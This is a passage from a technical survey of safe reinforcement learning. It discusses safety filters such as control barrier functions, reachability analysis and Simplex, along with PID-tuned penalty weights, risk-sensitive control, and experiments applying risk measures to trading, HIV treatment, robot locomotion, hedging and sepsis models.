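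It is often unclear what counts as the dose of a policy. The 2015 paper limits how far a new policy can move from the old one by mixing the two, so that at each step the robot follows the new policy with probability w and the old one otherwise. The weight w resembles a dose, but a medium dose may be the worst. If the old policy passes pedestrians on the left and the new one passes them on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them may drive straight into somebody. A speed limit is a better dose, since faster collisions generally do more damage. The number of robots can also be the dose, but a trial with five robots won't show the crowding that occurs when five hundred choose the same alley.

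Trials also depend on outcomes appearing quickly. The man in the French trial was already in hospital when the other five in his group took their next dose the following morning. A collision is obvious at once, but the effect of a stroke treatment policy may not appear for three months. If a fleet of robots makes 500 trips a day and a type of harm takes 30 days to appear, the fleet will make 15,000 more trips before anyone notices. Trial designers can wait between groups, or count a patient who is halfway through the observation period as half an observation. Developers can do the same if they accept slower updates.

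The rule of three and the other tests assume that subjects are independent. Patients usually are, unless the disease is infectious, and they differ enough that a drug that harms one may not harm another. Robots that run the same policy are more alike than any two patients. This helps because a fault in one robot reveals a fault in all of them, but it also means that they fail together. Robots can also influence one another. Suppose 100 robots drive for 30 days without an accident. If the main danger is snow, which affects the whole fleet at once, the company has 30 independent observations instead of 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% a day instead of 0.1%.

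Cluster trials in medicine assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment and analyse them as groups. A robot company could similarly release an update in a few cities at a time and compare results between cities instead of between trips. This takes longer, and it still misses any danger that appears only when every city uses the same policy.

Clinical trial rules assume that the treatment stays the same, and this is the assumption that fails most clearly here. If the robot's policy changes every night, 3,000 clean trips at 500 a day come from six different policies, each tested on only 500 trips. The usual solution is to freeze the version in use while a separate copy learns, and to test that copy before each release, as Dejavu does. The developers have to freeze everything that affects behaviour, because a robot that keeps adding to a map of its past trips may act differently next month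 even if its neural network has not changed.

A frozen policy can also become unsafe because the world changes, so testing has to continue after release. The betting test can detect this if the gambler instead makes money when costs are above the limit. Suppose the permitted collision rate is one in a thousand trips and the true rate rises to three in a thousand. Even with the best possible bets, the capital would take about 2,300 trips to reach 20, and the robots would hit about seven people in that time.

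## Safe sets, safety filters and feedback-tuned penalties from control engineering

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a standard that catastrophic failures on commercial aircraft must be rarer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this, and start again after every software update. Control engineers therefore supplement trials with a safety filter. They use a model of the machine to work out which states it can recover from, and the filter keeps it in those states whatever the main controller does.

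Such a filter saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student fainted in a tight turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The filter detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

The filter works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying, so engineers can verify it once and leave it unchanged while the policy keeps learning, which clinical trial rules do not allow. But the safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and the search for reward may lead a learning agent to exactly where the model is least accurate.

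### Safe sets and forward invariance

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set. The safe set contains only states from which some controller can keep the system out of failure indefinitely.

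A safe set must contain no failure states and must be forward invariant under the controller, which means that every path that starts in the set stays in it.

The size of the safe set depends on the machine. Suppose the delivery robot has to stay 1 m from a wall and can brake at 4 m/s². From 4 m/s it needs 2 m to stop, so at 3 m from the wall it is only just in the safe set. From 6 m/s it needs 4.5 m, so at the same distance it can no longer avoid the wall.

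### A robot approaching a wall

A control barrier function reduces forward invariance to a check on a single step. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here γ limits how much of the remaining margin the system may use up in one step, and has nothing to do with the discount factor. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, so it can approach zero but never fall below it. If the policy's action a_π fails the check, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that passes:

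minimise ‖a − a_π‖² over all actions a that satisfy the condition.

For the robot and the wall, let h be the distance minus 1 m, with a time step of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.2. Assume for now that the robot can change speed instantly. At 3 m from the wall, h is 2, so h must be at least 1.6 after the next step. The robot may therefore move 0.4 m closer, at a speed of 4 m/s. If the policy outputs 6 m/s towards the wall, the filter reduces it to 4 m/s. The filter leaves movement parallel to the wall unchanged, because changing it would not affect h. On the following steps the limit falls to 3.2 m/s and then 2.56 m/s, and the robot slows down without reaching the 1 m line.

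Now suppose the pavement slopes, and the robot drifts 0.05 m towards the wall in every step. The filter's model does not include the drift. If the policy keeps requesting full speed, the margin changes according to

h(next state) = 0.8 h(state) − 0.05.

The robot crosses the line on the tenth step, after one second, and settles at h = −0.05/0.2 = −0.25, which is 0.25 m inside the forbidden zone. There the filter makes the robot reverse at 0.5 m/s, cancelling the drift. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the same calculation to limit the error that arises when a simulator advances continuous motion in small steps.

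A smaller γ makes this problem worse, although it looks more cautious because the robot slows down earlier. With γ = 0.05, the robot also corrects more weakly once it has crossed the line, so it would settle at h = −1, against the wall.

The usual repair is to add the drift to the condition as a margin:

h(predicted next state) ≥ 0.8 h(state) + 0.05.

The robot then stays outside the forbidden zone, but its speed limit 3 m from the wall falls from 4 to 3.5 m/s. On level pavement, with no drift, it stops 1.25 m from the wall, so it can no longer use a gap 1.1 m from the wall. The margin also has to cover the largest possible drift. If the drift reaches 0.1 m per step, the robot again ends up 0.25 m inside the zone.

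### Reachability, prediction and trusted fallbacks

The function h was easy to write down because the robot could stop instantly. For a machine with momentum, the designer must find a safe set that accounts for braking, and the main kinds of filter do this in different ways.

| Filter | How it checks an action | Where the safe set comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Tests h after one step | The designer supplies h |
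| Reachability analysis | Looks up a value computed in advance | A calculation of the largest possible safe set |
| Predictive filter | Searches for a plan that ends in a known safe state | All states from which such a plan exists |
| Simplex | Measures how close the system is to the limit of the fallback policy | All states the fallback policy can handle |

Reachability analysis gives every state a value V, the smallest margin the system will have from then on if it does everything it can to stay safe. With ℓ(s) as the present margin,

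V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(next state) }.

This resembles the Bellman equation, but with a minimum over time instead of a sum. When the robot is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it can stop within 0.5 m, so V is 1.5. At 4 m/s, V is zero, and at 6 m/s it is negative. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set.

The difficulty is that the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, a grid of distance and speed has 10,000 cells, but a grid of six variables has a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives six continuous variables as the practical limit. Beyond that, researchers approximate V with a neural network and lose the guarantee.

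At every step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's action, obeys all the limits and ends in a terminal safe set, so it doesn't have to compute the whole safe set in advance. Without the terminal set, a plan could end just before a collision and still pass. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations.

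For the delivery robot, the terminal set could be all states in which it stands still at a safe distance from everything. But with a horizon of one second, the filter could never allow a speed of 6 m/s, even in an empty square, because the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop. A longer horizon allows higher speeds but takes longer to compute. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) tests the method on racing, where cars operate at their physical limits and unnecessary caution makes them slower.

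The Simplex design has a monitor, a switch and a fallback controller. In the version that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, engineers first design a simple fallback controller and calculate an ellipsoid of states in which it keeps the system safe. The monitor tracks how close the current state is to the edge of the ellipsoid, and the switch gives the fallback controller control before the system reaches that edge. No optimisation has to run while the robot moves.

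Simplex thus determines in advance whether the fallback works from the present state, a question that Knight Capital's engineers faced in the middle of a crisis. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three related designs by the set of states in which each does not override the main controller. A weak fallback makes this set small, because the filter has to intervene while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

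### Learning behind a filter

Designers can use a filter during training, after deployment or both. Yang and colleagues compared these options in a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained some policies with a barrier filter, and some with an extra reward for actions the filter would not need to change. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the robot reached its goal.

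| Training | With the filter at deployment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not applicable | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not applicable | 51.4% |

The policy trained only with the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without any protection. Its training data never included the consequences of its own unsafe actions, so it didn't learn to avoid them. A company that trains a policy this way can't later remove the filter to save computing power.

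The safety reward largely solves this. Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter. They left the filter out partly because noisy sensors make it hard to use on a real robot. But in the simulation, the method still failed in about one layout in fourteen without the filter, so it falls far short of the certainty that makes filters attractive.

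Adding a filter only at deployment causes other problems, because the policy was trained without it and may keep selecting the same forbidden action. Oh and colleagues describe the resulting "chattering", in which control alternates between the policy and the filter. The delivery robot might keep turning towards the car park, only for the filter to turn it back.

Oh and colleagues prove that training behind a safety filter need not reduce performance, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero, which is much stricter than the expected-cost budget of a constrained Markov decision process. They define a perfect filter as one that always outputs an action that keeps the system in the largest safe set and never changes an action that would already do so.

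Any learning algorithm is safe throughout training when its actions pass through such a filter. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here, and the policy it finds, run through the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. This is because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the agent can still carry out every safe policy but no unsafe one.

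The proof assumes that the dynamics do not change, that training starts in the safe set and that a perfect filter exists. The barrier filter in the wall example is not perfect because it cut the speed from 6 m/s to 4 m/s, when a robot that can stop instantly could safely have continued at 6 m/s for several more steps. An agent rewarded for speed would earn a lower return with this filter.

A perfect filter may not exist if disturbances have no upper limit. If a gust of any strength is possible, however unlikely, no position near a road is certain to be safe, and the largest safe set may be empty.

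Oh and colleagues also tested imperfect filters on two simulated driving tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car would end up in a known safe state, such as standing still. There were no violations with this filter. Another filter used a neural approximation of V and had some violations, but fewer than constrained policy optimisation or an ordinary algorithm without a filter. Policies trained behind either filter achieved at least as much reward as the alternatives. In one task the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the agent lost less time to crashes.

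### Filters and penalties on the same tasks

Cao and colleagues found a less favourable result for ordinary filters. They compared several methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood sugar with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over rough ground. Each cell shows the average return followed by the average number of safety violations over five training runs.

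| Method | Cart and pole | Blood sugar | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| Adaptive penalty on cost | 475 / 99 | −193 / 24 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
| Barrier filter | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| Simplex | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| AutoSafe, the new method | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

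Simplex was much safer than the adaptive penalty on every task, but its returns were poor on the cart and the quadrotor. When Simplex switches to the fallback policy, the executed action no longer depends on the learned policy. Many mistakes then lead to the same outcome, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

To test this explanation, Cao and colleagues used a fallback policy that steers the cart to the centre of its track and gave the agent a target up to 20 cm from the centre. Simplex did worse with more distant targets, which conflict more with the fallback policy. With an offset target, the frequency of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, while the error in the agent's value estimates rose sharply.

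AutoSafe blends the two policies instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × fallback action.

The weight λ rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its edge, so the learned policy still affects the outcome during most interventions. Random exploration is also scaled by 1 − λ, so it shrinks as the system nears the edge. AutoSafe had no violations in any run.

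However, the average of two sensible actions can be dangerous, so blending has the same weakness as mixing an old policy with a new one. AutoSafe guards against this by giving the fallback full control when the monitor detects an imminent violation, so it still depends on the same kind of safety certificate as Simplex.

Some of the other results raise doubts about the comparison. The quadrotor had about a hundred times as many violations with the adaptive penalty as with no safety method, and the four-legged robot had nine times as many with the barrier filter. Poor tuning or an unsuitable barrier function could explain these results. The comparison between Simplex and AutoSafe is more informative because both use the same fallback design.

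It does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which concerns perfect filters and unlimited training. An ellipsoid around a simple fallback policy is usually much smaller than the largest safe set, and real training ends after a limited number of steps.

### The penalty weight as a controller's output

Control engineering has also changed how researchers set the adaptive penalty in constrained learning. Let λ now be the weight on cost, and e the excess of the average cost over the budget. After each update, the ordinary method sets

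λ_new = max(0, λ + K_I e), where K_I is a fixed step size.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised the standard Lagrange multiplier update as integral control, in which the output depends on the sum of all past errors. Integral control alone tends to overshoot. For example, if a heater's power depends only on how cold the room has been so far, the power is highest when the room reaches the right temperature, so the room overheats.

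In the same way, λ peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. It then pushes the cost too low and shrinks until the policy becomes dangerous again. Stooke and colleagues observed such cycles in their experiments, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

The remedy is the controller used in most industrial machinery, known as PID for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I × sum of past e + K_D × recent rise in cost).

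The proportional term rises and falls with the current excess, which damps the swings. The derivative term responds while the cost is still rising towards the budget, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability.

In a simplified model of this damping, each update lowers the excess by λ minus the weight at which reward and cost balance. With only an integral term (K_I = 0.1), the swings grow by about 5% per update. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 makes them shrink by more than a fifth per update.

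In simulated navigation tasks, the PID version damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations during training. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and the ordinary penalty in its experiments, even after considerable tuning.

Even a perfect PID controller would only hold the average cost at the budget, because it measures only the average. In one navigation task from *Saute RL*, an unconstrained agent had a mean cost of 19.9 per episode, and the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 68. The PID version lowered the mean to 13.7, but its worst 1% had costs of at least 83. The paper's method, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's state, had a mean cost of 0.2 and no cost in at least 99% of episodes.

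A designer could feed the tail cost into the PID controller instead of the mean cost, but the tail cost is a much noisier measurement, and the derivative term would amplify the noise.

### Risk aversion as robust control

Entropic risk, which gives large costs exponential weight, is closely related to H-infinity control. An H-infinity controller limits how much any disturbance, random or malicious, can be amplified by keeping the total squared error below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance. David Jacobson showed in 1973 that a risk-averse controller for random noise can be identical to one that plays against an opponent, and Keith Glover and John Doyle connected this result to H-infinity control in 1988.

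One step is enough to show why. Suppose the controller aims for an error m, a random push w with variance 1 is added to it, and the cost is (m + w)². For normally distributed pushes and a risk aversion β below 0.5, the entropic risk is

m² / (1 − 2β) + a constant that does not depend on m.

Now replace the random push with an opponent who chooses w to do the most damage but has to pay w²/(2β) for it. The worst case is

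max over w of { (m + w)² − w²/(2β) } = m² / (1 − 2β).

Both controllers multiply m² by the same factor, so they make the same trade-off between error and effort. The factor is 2 at β = 0.25 and grows without limit as β approaches 0.5. Beyond 0.5, no controller can provide a finite guarantee.

The opponent plays the same role as the one in the dual form of coherent risk measures, but it disturbs the system directly instead of changing probabilities. A designer can therefore choose β based on how large a disturbance the controller should withstand, which is easier to test on a machine than a risk preference. The exact match with H-infinity control holds for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, so it does not apply to most neural policies.

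H-infinity control also does not recognise forbidden zones, because it permits a larger error whenever the disturbance is larger. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, connect risk aversion to safe sets in another way. They maximise the long-run rate

lim over n → ∞ of (1/n) log P(the system stays in the safe set for n steps).

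If a system has a 99.9% chance of staying in the safe set at every step, its chance of staying there for 1,000 steps is only 37%. The long-run exponential growth rate of this probability is zero if the system never leaves the set and negative if it continues to risk leaving. Because the probability of staying for many steps is a product of the probabilities at each step, Lin and colleagues can rewrite the problem as an exponential criterion like the one behind entropic risk.

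Their system has an emergency controller that maximises this rate, assuming the regular controller takes the worst possible action. The regular controller minimises the average operating cost. The system learns without a model of the dynamics, but it probably has to leave the safe set during training to learn which actions lead out of it, so it is better suited to training in a simulator than on a pavement.

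### When the assumptions fail

A safety filter needs a model whose errors have a known bound. Without that bound, the filter can make violations more frequent. Yin and colleagues simulated a cart balancing a pole, disturbed the commands sent to it, and applied a predictive filter that used a linear approximation of the cart's motion. In one tracking task, the system broke its limits in 68% of time steps with the filter and in 23% without it. With a stronger disturbance, the filter found no valid plan.

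Training makes such errors matter more, because a robot rewarded for fast deliveries learns to drive at exactly the speed the filter allows and to pass people at exactly the permitted distance. A human driver who stays well away from the limit might never notice a 10 cm error in the model, but the error will affect the trained policy on every trip.

People are harder to model than fixed obstacles such as walls. If a safety filter assumes that any pedestrian might suddenly run in any direction, a robot can't safely go onto a busy pavement at all. If the filter assumes that pedestrians will keep walking as they are, the robot can move, but the safety guarantee fails when a child turns round. The designer has to choose a bound between these extremes, using evidence about how people move, such as how fast children run, because the bound can't be derived from mathematics alone.

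The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the current state, which is even harder to measure for a patient than for a robot. At 4 m/s, a camera image that is 0.2 seconds old places the robot 0.8 m from its true position, more than three times the error caused by the drift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among a safety filter's requirements.

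The system must also have enough control to recover. On ice, the robot might brake at 1 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². Its highest safe speed at 3 m from the wall then falls from 4 to 2 m/s, and a filter designed for dry pavement will react too late. An insulin pump can add insulin but cannot remove it, so its safe set must account for the insulin already in the patient's body.

Sometimes no permitted action exists. If a cyclist approaches from behind and a pedestrian from the front, the robot may be unable to keep its distance from both, so *Physical AI* also calls for a fallback for cases where the filter's optimisation fails.

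A filter can also keep the robot safe but stuck. Suppose the goal is directly behind a pillar and the policy outputs a command to move straight ahead. The permitted action closest to that command may be to stop, in which case the robot will stay in front of the pillar indefinitely. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name such deadlocks and cases where no action is permitted as open problems for barrier filters.

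Finally, someone has to define failure. This is easy for a minimum distance of 1 m or a dangerously low blood sugar level. It is much harder for tailgating, where the acceptable gap depends on speed, weather and the other driver, or for a robot arm that must not spill the contents of an open bag.

### Learned filters

Engineers can infer the failure set from the behavior of people who avoid it, instead of writing it down. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) start with a controller that ignores safety and recordings of experts doing the same task safely. Where the experts depart from the controller's route, they are presumably avoiding something unsafe.

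The algorithm labels as unsafe the states that the controller visits but the experts do not, and trains a neural barrier function on these labels. It worked well in four simulated tasks, but it needs expert recordings that cover the safe states. If the experts avoid a street because it has a bad surface, the filter will treat the street as dangerous. Neural barriers also lack the guarantee that a barrier derived from a model would have.

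Filters that work directly from camera images can be used when the state isn't measured and the failure set hasn't been written down. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how that state changes with each action. People label images as showing a spill or not, and the algorithm then applies reachability analysis to the latent states.

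An earlier filter of this kind stopped a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents, but it also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. One reason was that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives almost the same score to every image until just before a spill, so the filter could not tell slightly risky actions from safe ones. Another was that the filter's value estimates came from a cautious policy that seldom tried the actions needed for the task.

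Nakamura and colleagues forced the score to change gradually and added data from the task policy. The robot then lifted the bag without spilling in 80% of attempts, up from 38%, but the filter has no formal guarantee.

Yin and colleagues try to recover a guarantee by verifying the filter after training. Their learned filter has the same mathematical form as a predictive filter, so they can search for the worst combination of starting state and requested action. If the filter keeps the system in the safe set for that combination, it is safe for every policy. In the cart experiment, the learned filter had no violations in any setting, including those where the model-based filter failed.

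But the certificate applies only to linear dynamics, and the simulated cart is nonlinear, so the evidence for safety on the cart comes from the test, which ran 100 episodes per setting. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of episodes would contain a violation. The verification also requires the equations of motion, so an engineer without them can train the filter but cannot certify it.

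## Experiments that apply one method in several fields

A direct way to test whether a risk method transfers is to run the same algorithm in at least two fields and see whether it helps in each. The experiment should include a baseline that practitioners in each field would recognise, such as an even split between assets in finance, a standard drug regimen in medicine or a hand-designed controller in robotics. Without one, the experiment only compares learning algorithms with each other. It should also test the algorithm outside its training conditions, where a field's assumptions tend to fail.

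### One risk measure in trading, medicine and locomotion

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) comes closest to this standard. Its algorithm optimises weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions, applied once to the return of the whole episode. It extends Moghimi and Ku's earlier method to continuous actions, such as drug doses or motor torques. They prove that a version for finitely many states and actions converges, but their best results come from a continuous version that the proof does not cover.

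All scores use a scale on which a random policy averages 0 and an expert policy 100, so a higher CVaR is better. Each result is an average over five training runs.

In the simplest task, the agent trades a simulated asset whose price keeps drifting back towards 1. At α = 0.2, the static agent and an agent with an iterated risk measure had similar CVaR, but the static agent earned more on average. Because the two agents also used different base algorithms, Moghimi and Ku ran a second comparison that changed only how the risk measure was applied. The iterated version again became more cautious and earned less on average when risk aversion was high. This is their cleanest evidence for the static measure, but it comes from a single trading simulator.

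The HIV task simulates a patient for 1,000 days. Every 20 days, the agent receives six measurements of blood cells and virus and sets the doses of two drugs, whose effectiveness varies at random. The objective puts 40% of the weight on the mean and 60% on CVaR at α = 0.1. In the locomotion tasks, simulated robots run, hop or walk, and the objective puts 20% on the mean and 80% on CVaR at α = 0.2. The table shows the CVaR achieved by two standard algorithms, TD3 and DSAC, each with and without a risk measure.

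| Task | TD3, average only | TD3, static risk | DSAC, average only | DSAC, iterated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 44.6 | 53.8 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| Running | 76.4 | 93.3 | 67.6 | 69.9 |
| Hopping | 95.3 | 99.1 | 52.9 | 46.6 |
| Walking | 67.0 | 93.6 | 31.0 | 27.3 |

On the HIV task, the static agent, which uses TD3, scored 53.8 and DSAC scored 30.8, but TD3 was already 17 points ahead when both maximised the average. Adding a risk measure raised TD3's score by 9 points and DSAC's by 3. With five runs each, the standard error of that 6-point difference is about 8. Moghimi and Ku also point out that DSAC's value estimates include a bonus for random actions. The risk measure distorts this bonus too, which may explain part of DSAC's poor results.

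The risk-averse version of TD3 also had a higher average score on the HIV task than plain TD3, 100.3 compared with 71.7. If plain TD3 had found the policy with the highest average score, no risk-averse version could have beaten that average. The risk-averse version must therefore have learned better in general, perhaps because it models the whole distribution of returns. Running it with all the weight on the mean would separate this improvement from the effect of risk aversion. Moghimi and Ku did this for their portfolio task but not for HIV.

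The locomotion tasks have a similar problem. When the running robot exceeds a speed limit, it has a 10% chance at each step of losing 70 points, an average loss of 7 points per step. That is about twice what the expert policy earns per step. The hopping robot loses an average of 5 points per step when it leans too far, while its expert earns about 3.2. Avoiding these penalties therefore also benefits an agent trained only to maximize its average return. A higher CVaR in these tasks may show that the agent learned the task better, without showing that it gave up average return to improve its worst outcomes.

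### Learning from a fixed log

Moghimi and Ku also trained agents on logged data, using a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions. The next table gives this version's CVaR, with the standard deviation across runs. The static objective for the portfolio task puts 20% of the weight on the mean and 80% on CVaR at α = 0.2.

| Task | Average only | Static risk |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, unseen prices | 0.8 ± 2.2 | 30.7 ± 15.9 |
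| HIV treatment | 37.3 ± 2.4 | 43.7 ± 1.7 |
| Running | 43.2 ± 2.6 | 38.6 ± 13.1 |
| Hopping | 56.6 ± 14.6 | 43.4 ± 3.9 |
| Walking | 69.8 ± 20.5 | 81.9 ± 4.5 |

Only the portfolio and HIV gains are large compared with the variation between runs. On the running and hopping tasks, the risk measure lowered the score, which Moghimi and Ku attribute to noisy estimates of the worst outcomes. These results suggest that the static objective can help in finance and medicine, but that its benefit in robotics depends on the task and the data.

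The iterated measure did badly on the HIV log. One algorithm using this measure scored 10.9, while the ordinary algorithm it was built on scored 35.1. The ordinary algorithm is already pessimistic, and Moghimi and Ku think the two kinds of caution together kept the agent away from better treatments.

### Twenty years of prices and an even split

The portfolio task uses real daily prices from 2005 to 2024. The agent divides its money among an American share fund, a gold fund and cash, and pays 0.25% of the value of each trade. It trains on the first 80% of the period and is tested on the remaining 20%. Each episode lasts three months.

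On the test data, training on CVaR alone raised the tail score from 0.8 to 33.2, which means the average loss in the worst fifth of episodes fell from about 8% to about 4.5%. However, the standard deviation across the five runs was 40.6. The result would be similar if three runs stayed in shares and scored about 1, while two moved entirely into cash and scored about 74. Those scores would give a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 40.

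The maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, stayed at about 24% and barely varied between runs. This is hard to reconcile with such different tail scores. A run that held only cash would have no drawdown, so the reported average may leave such runs out.

The objective with 20% of the weight on the mean gave steadier results, reducing the maximum drawdown from 24% to 15%, but the average score fell from 100 to 85. With all the weight on the mean, the new algorithm had a tail score of only 0.9, so the improvement came from the risk measure.

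The journal version, *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2026), adds a baseline from finance that splits the portfolio equally among the three assets. This rule requires no learning and had a better tail score than any of the trained policies.

| Strategy on unseen prices | Average score | CVaR score | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the average only | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
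| 20% mean, 80% CVaR | 84.5 | 30.7 | 0.46 |
| CVaR only | 87.4 | 33.2 | 0.86 |
| Equal split | 89.0 | 40.8 | 1.08 |

The equal split's reported maximum drawdown of 3.6% is probably not comparable with the other drawdowns. The equal split's average loss in the worst fifth of three-month episodes was about 3.6%, so its largest fall over the whole test period was almost certainly greater. Its advantage in CVaR and Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation) does not depend on the drawdown figure.

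Moghimi and Ku explain that the training log came from an agent that pursued high returns and rarely diversified. Their algorithm has to stay near the logged actions, so it could not discover an even split. Hospital records have the same overlap problem, but an investor could have tested an even split on past prices. The experiment therefore imposed a limitation of medical data on a financial problem that does not have it.

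The test's four years also contain only 16 separate three-month periods, so the worst fifth depends on about three of them, however many overlapping episodes the researchers draw. A policy that did well in those three periods might not do well in the next crisis.

For the other tasks, Moghimi and Ku compare their agents only with other learning algorithms, not with a fixed drug regimen for HIV or a hand-designed controller for the robots. The one baseline from outside machine learning performed best in its comparison, which is a reason to include such baselines in the other tasks.

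### A barrier filter on a hedging agent

Some researchers combine tools from finance and control engineering. *Tail-Safe Hedging* applies a control barrier filter to an agent that hedges options on American shares. The agent also trades instruments linked to the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. It learns to minimise CVaR as α falls from about 0.1 to about 0.025. During training, a PID controller adjusts how often the worst outcomes are sampled.

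At each step, the agent proposes a trade and the filter finds the closest one that satisfies a set of business rules. These include:

- limits on leverage, short sales and drawdown
- a maximum size for each trade and a maximum change from the previous trade
- a band around the target exposure, which shrinks as the options approach expiry
- a requirement that the trade agree in direction with several pricing and hedging signals.

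The filter records which rule changed a trade and by how much. *Tail-Safe Hedging* assigns people to respond to each kind of event. An ordinary correction goes into the log. If the filter relaxes a rule, risk staff freeze part of the trading and look for the cause within a day. If the solver fails, the system switches to a simpler baseline. Knight Capital's monitor had no such alarms, so this plan transfers a practice as well as a measure. The paper does not test the proposed procedure with a trading firm.

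The main safety result is that the agent never broke a hard constraint when the filter could find a trade without relaxing any rule. This is nearly true by definition, because such a trade satisfies all the rules in the filter's model. It would be more informative to know how often no such trade existed, but the results section calls these cases rare without giving a rate.

The proof also requires a known upper bound on how far the market can move the system in one step. This bound matters little for a cap on the number of shares held, since the agent controls its own holdings, but it matters a lot for a drawdown limit. Suppose a fund has fallen from 100 to 92 and must not fall below 90. If the bound is a 3% fall in share prices per step, the filter will allow the fund to hold about 67 in shares. A 20% crash would then cost the fund 13, leaving it at 79, and no trade could prevent the loss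 once the market had moved.

The simulated markets do not test this case properly because their prices move continuously, without the jumps found in real markets. The experiments vary volatility, the link between share prices and volatility, trading costs and time to expiry. In the plots, the worst 1–3% of outcomes are better than with a version that uses only the filter, while ordinary results are similar. The paper compares its variants in words and plots, and leaves tests on historical data to later work.

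### Exact answers about an uncertain patient model

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies probabilistic model checking, a method from systems verification, to medicine. Engineers use this method to calculate the exact probability that a modelled system will reach a certain state. The COOL-MC tool applies it to a trained policy and builds only the states the policy can reach, which keeps the calculation manageable when the full model is too large.

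In a toy model from the paper, a patient given one treatment survives immediately with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves to a state from which 80% survive. The exact survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Under the alternative treatment, the patient dies with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches that same state, so the survival probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model checker does the same calculation for hundreds of states and can also check the order of events, such as whether a patient reaches discharge without first passing through a state of severe organ failure.

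Gross applied COOL-MC to the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The policy first learned to imitate expert choices, then trained with a shield that replaced forbidden actions. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in the model. But when Gross removed individual inputs and measured how the policy's choices changed, the results showed that it relied mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition.

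Ren and Liao's audit raised a similar concern about an agent that received earlier doses as input. Gross suggests that the policy learned to continue previous treatment, which might fail on new patients. The dose history could instead be serving as a label for the state. Each state in the benchmark has fixed values for 47 clinical features, and a neural network may need only a few of them to tell the states apart. Either way, the benchmark's survival score would not reveal the problem.

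The verification removes sampling error from the evaluation, but any errors in the model still affect the result. If the 80% survival rate in the toy example came from 20 patients, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 62% to 98%, and the calculated survival probability of 0.86 could then lie between about 0.74 and 0.98. In ICU-Sepsis, many of the transition probabilities are assumptions.

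### Taking the cost budget into other fields

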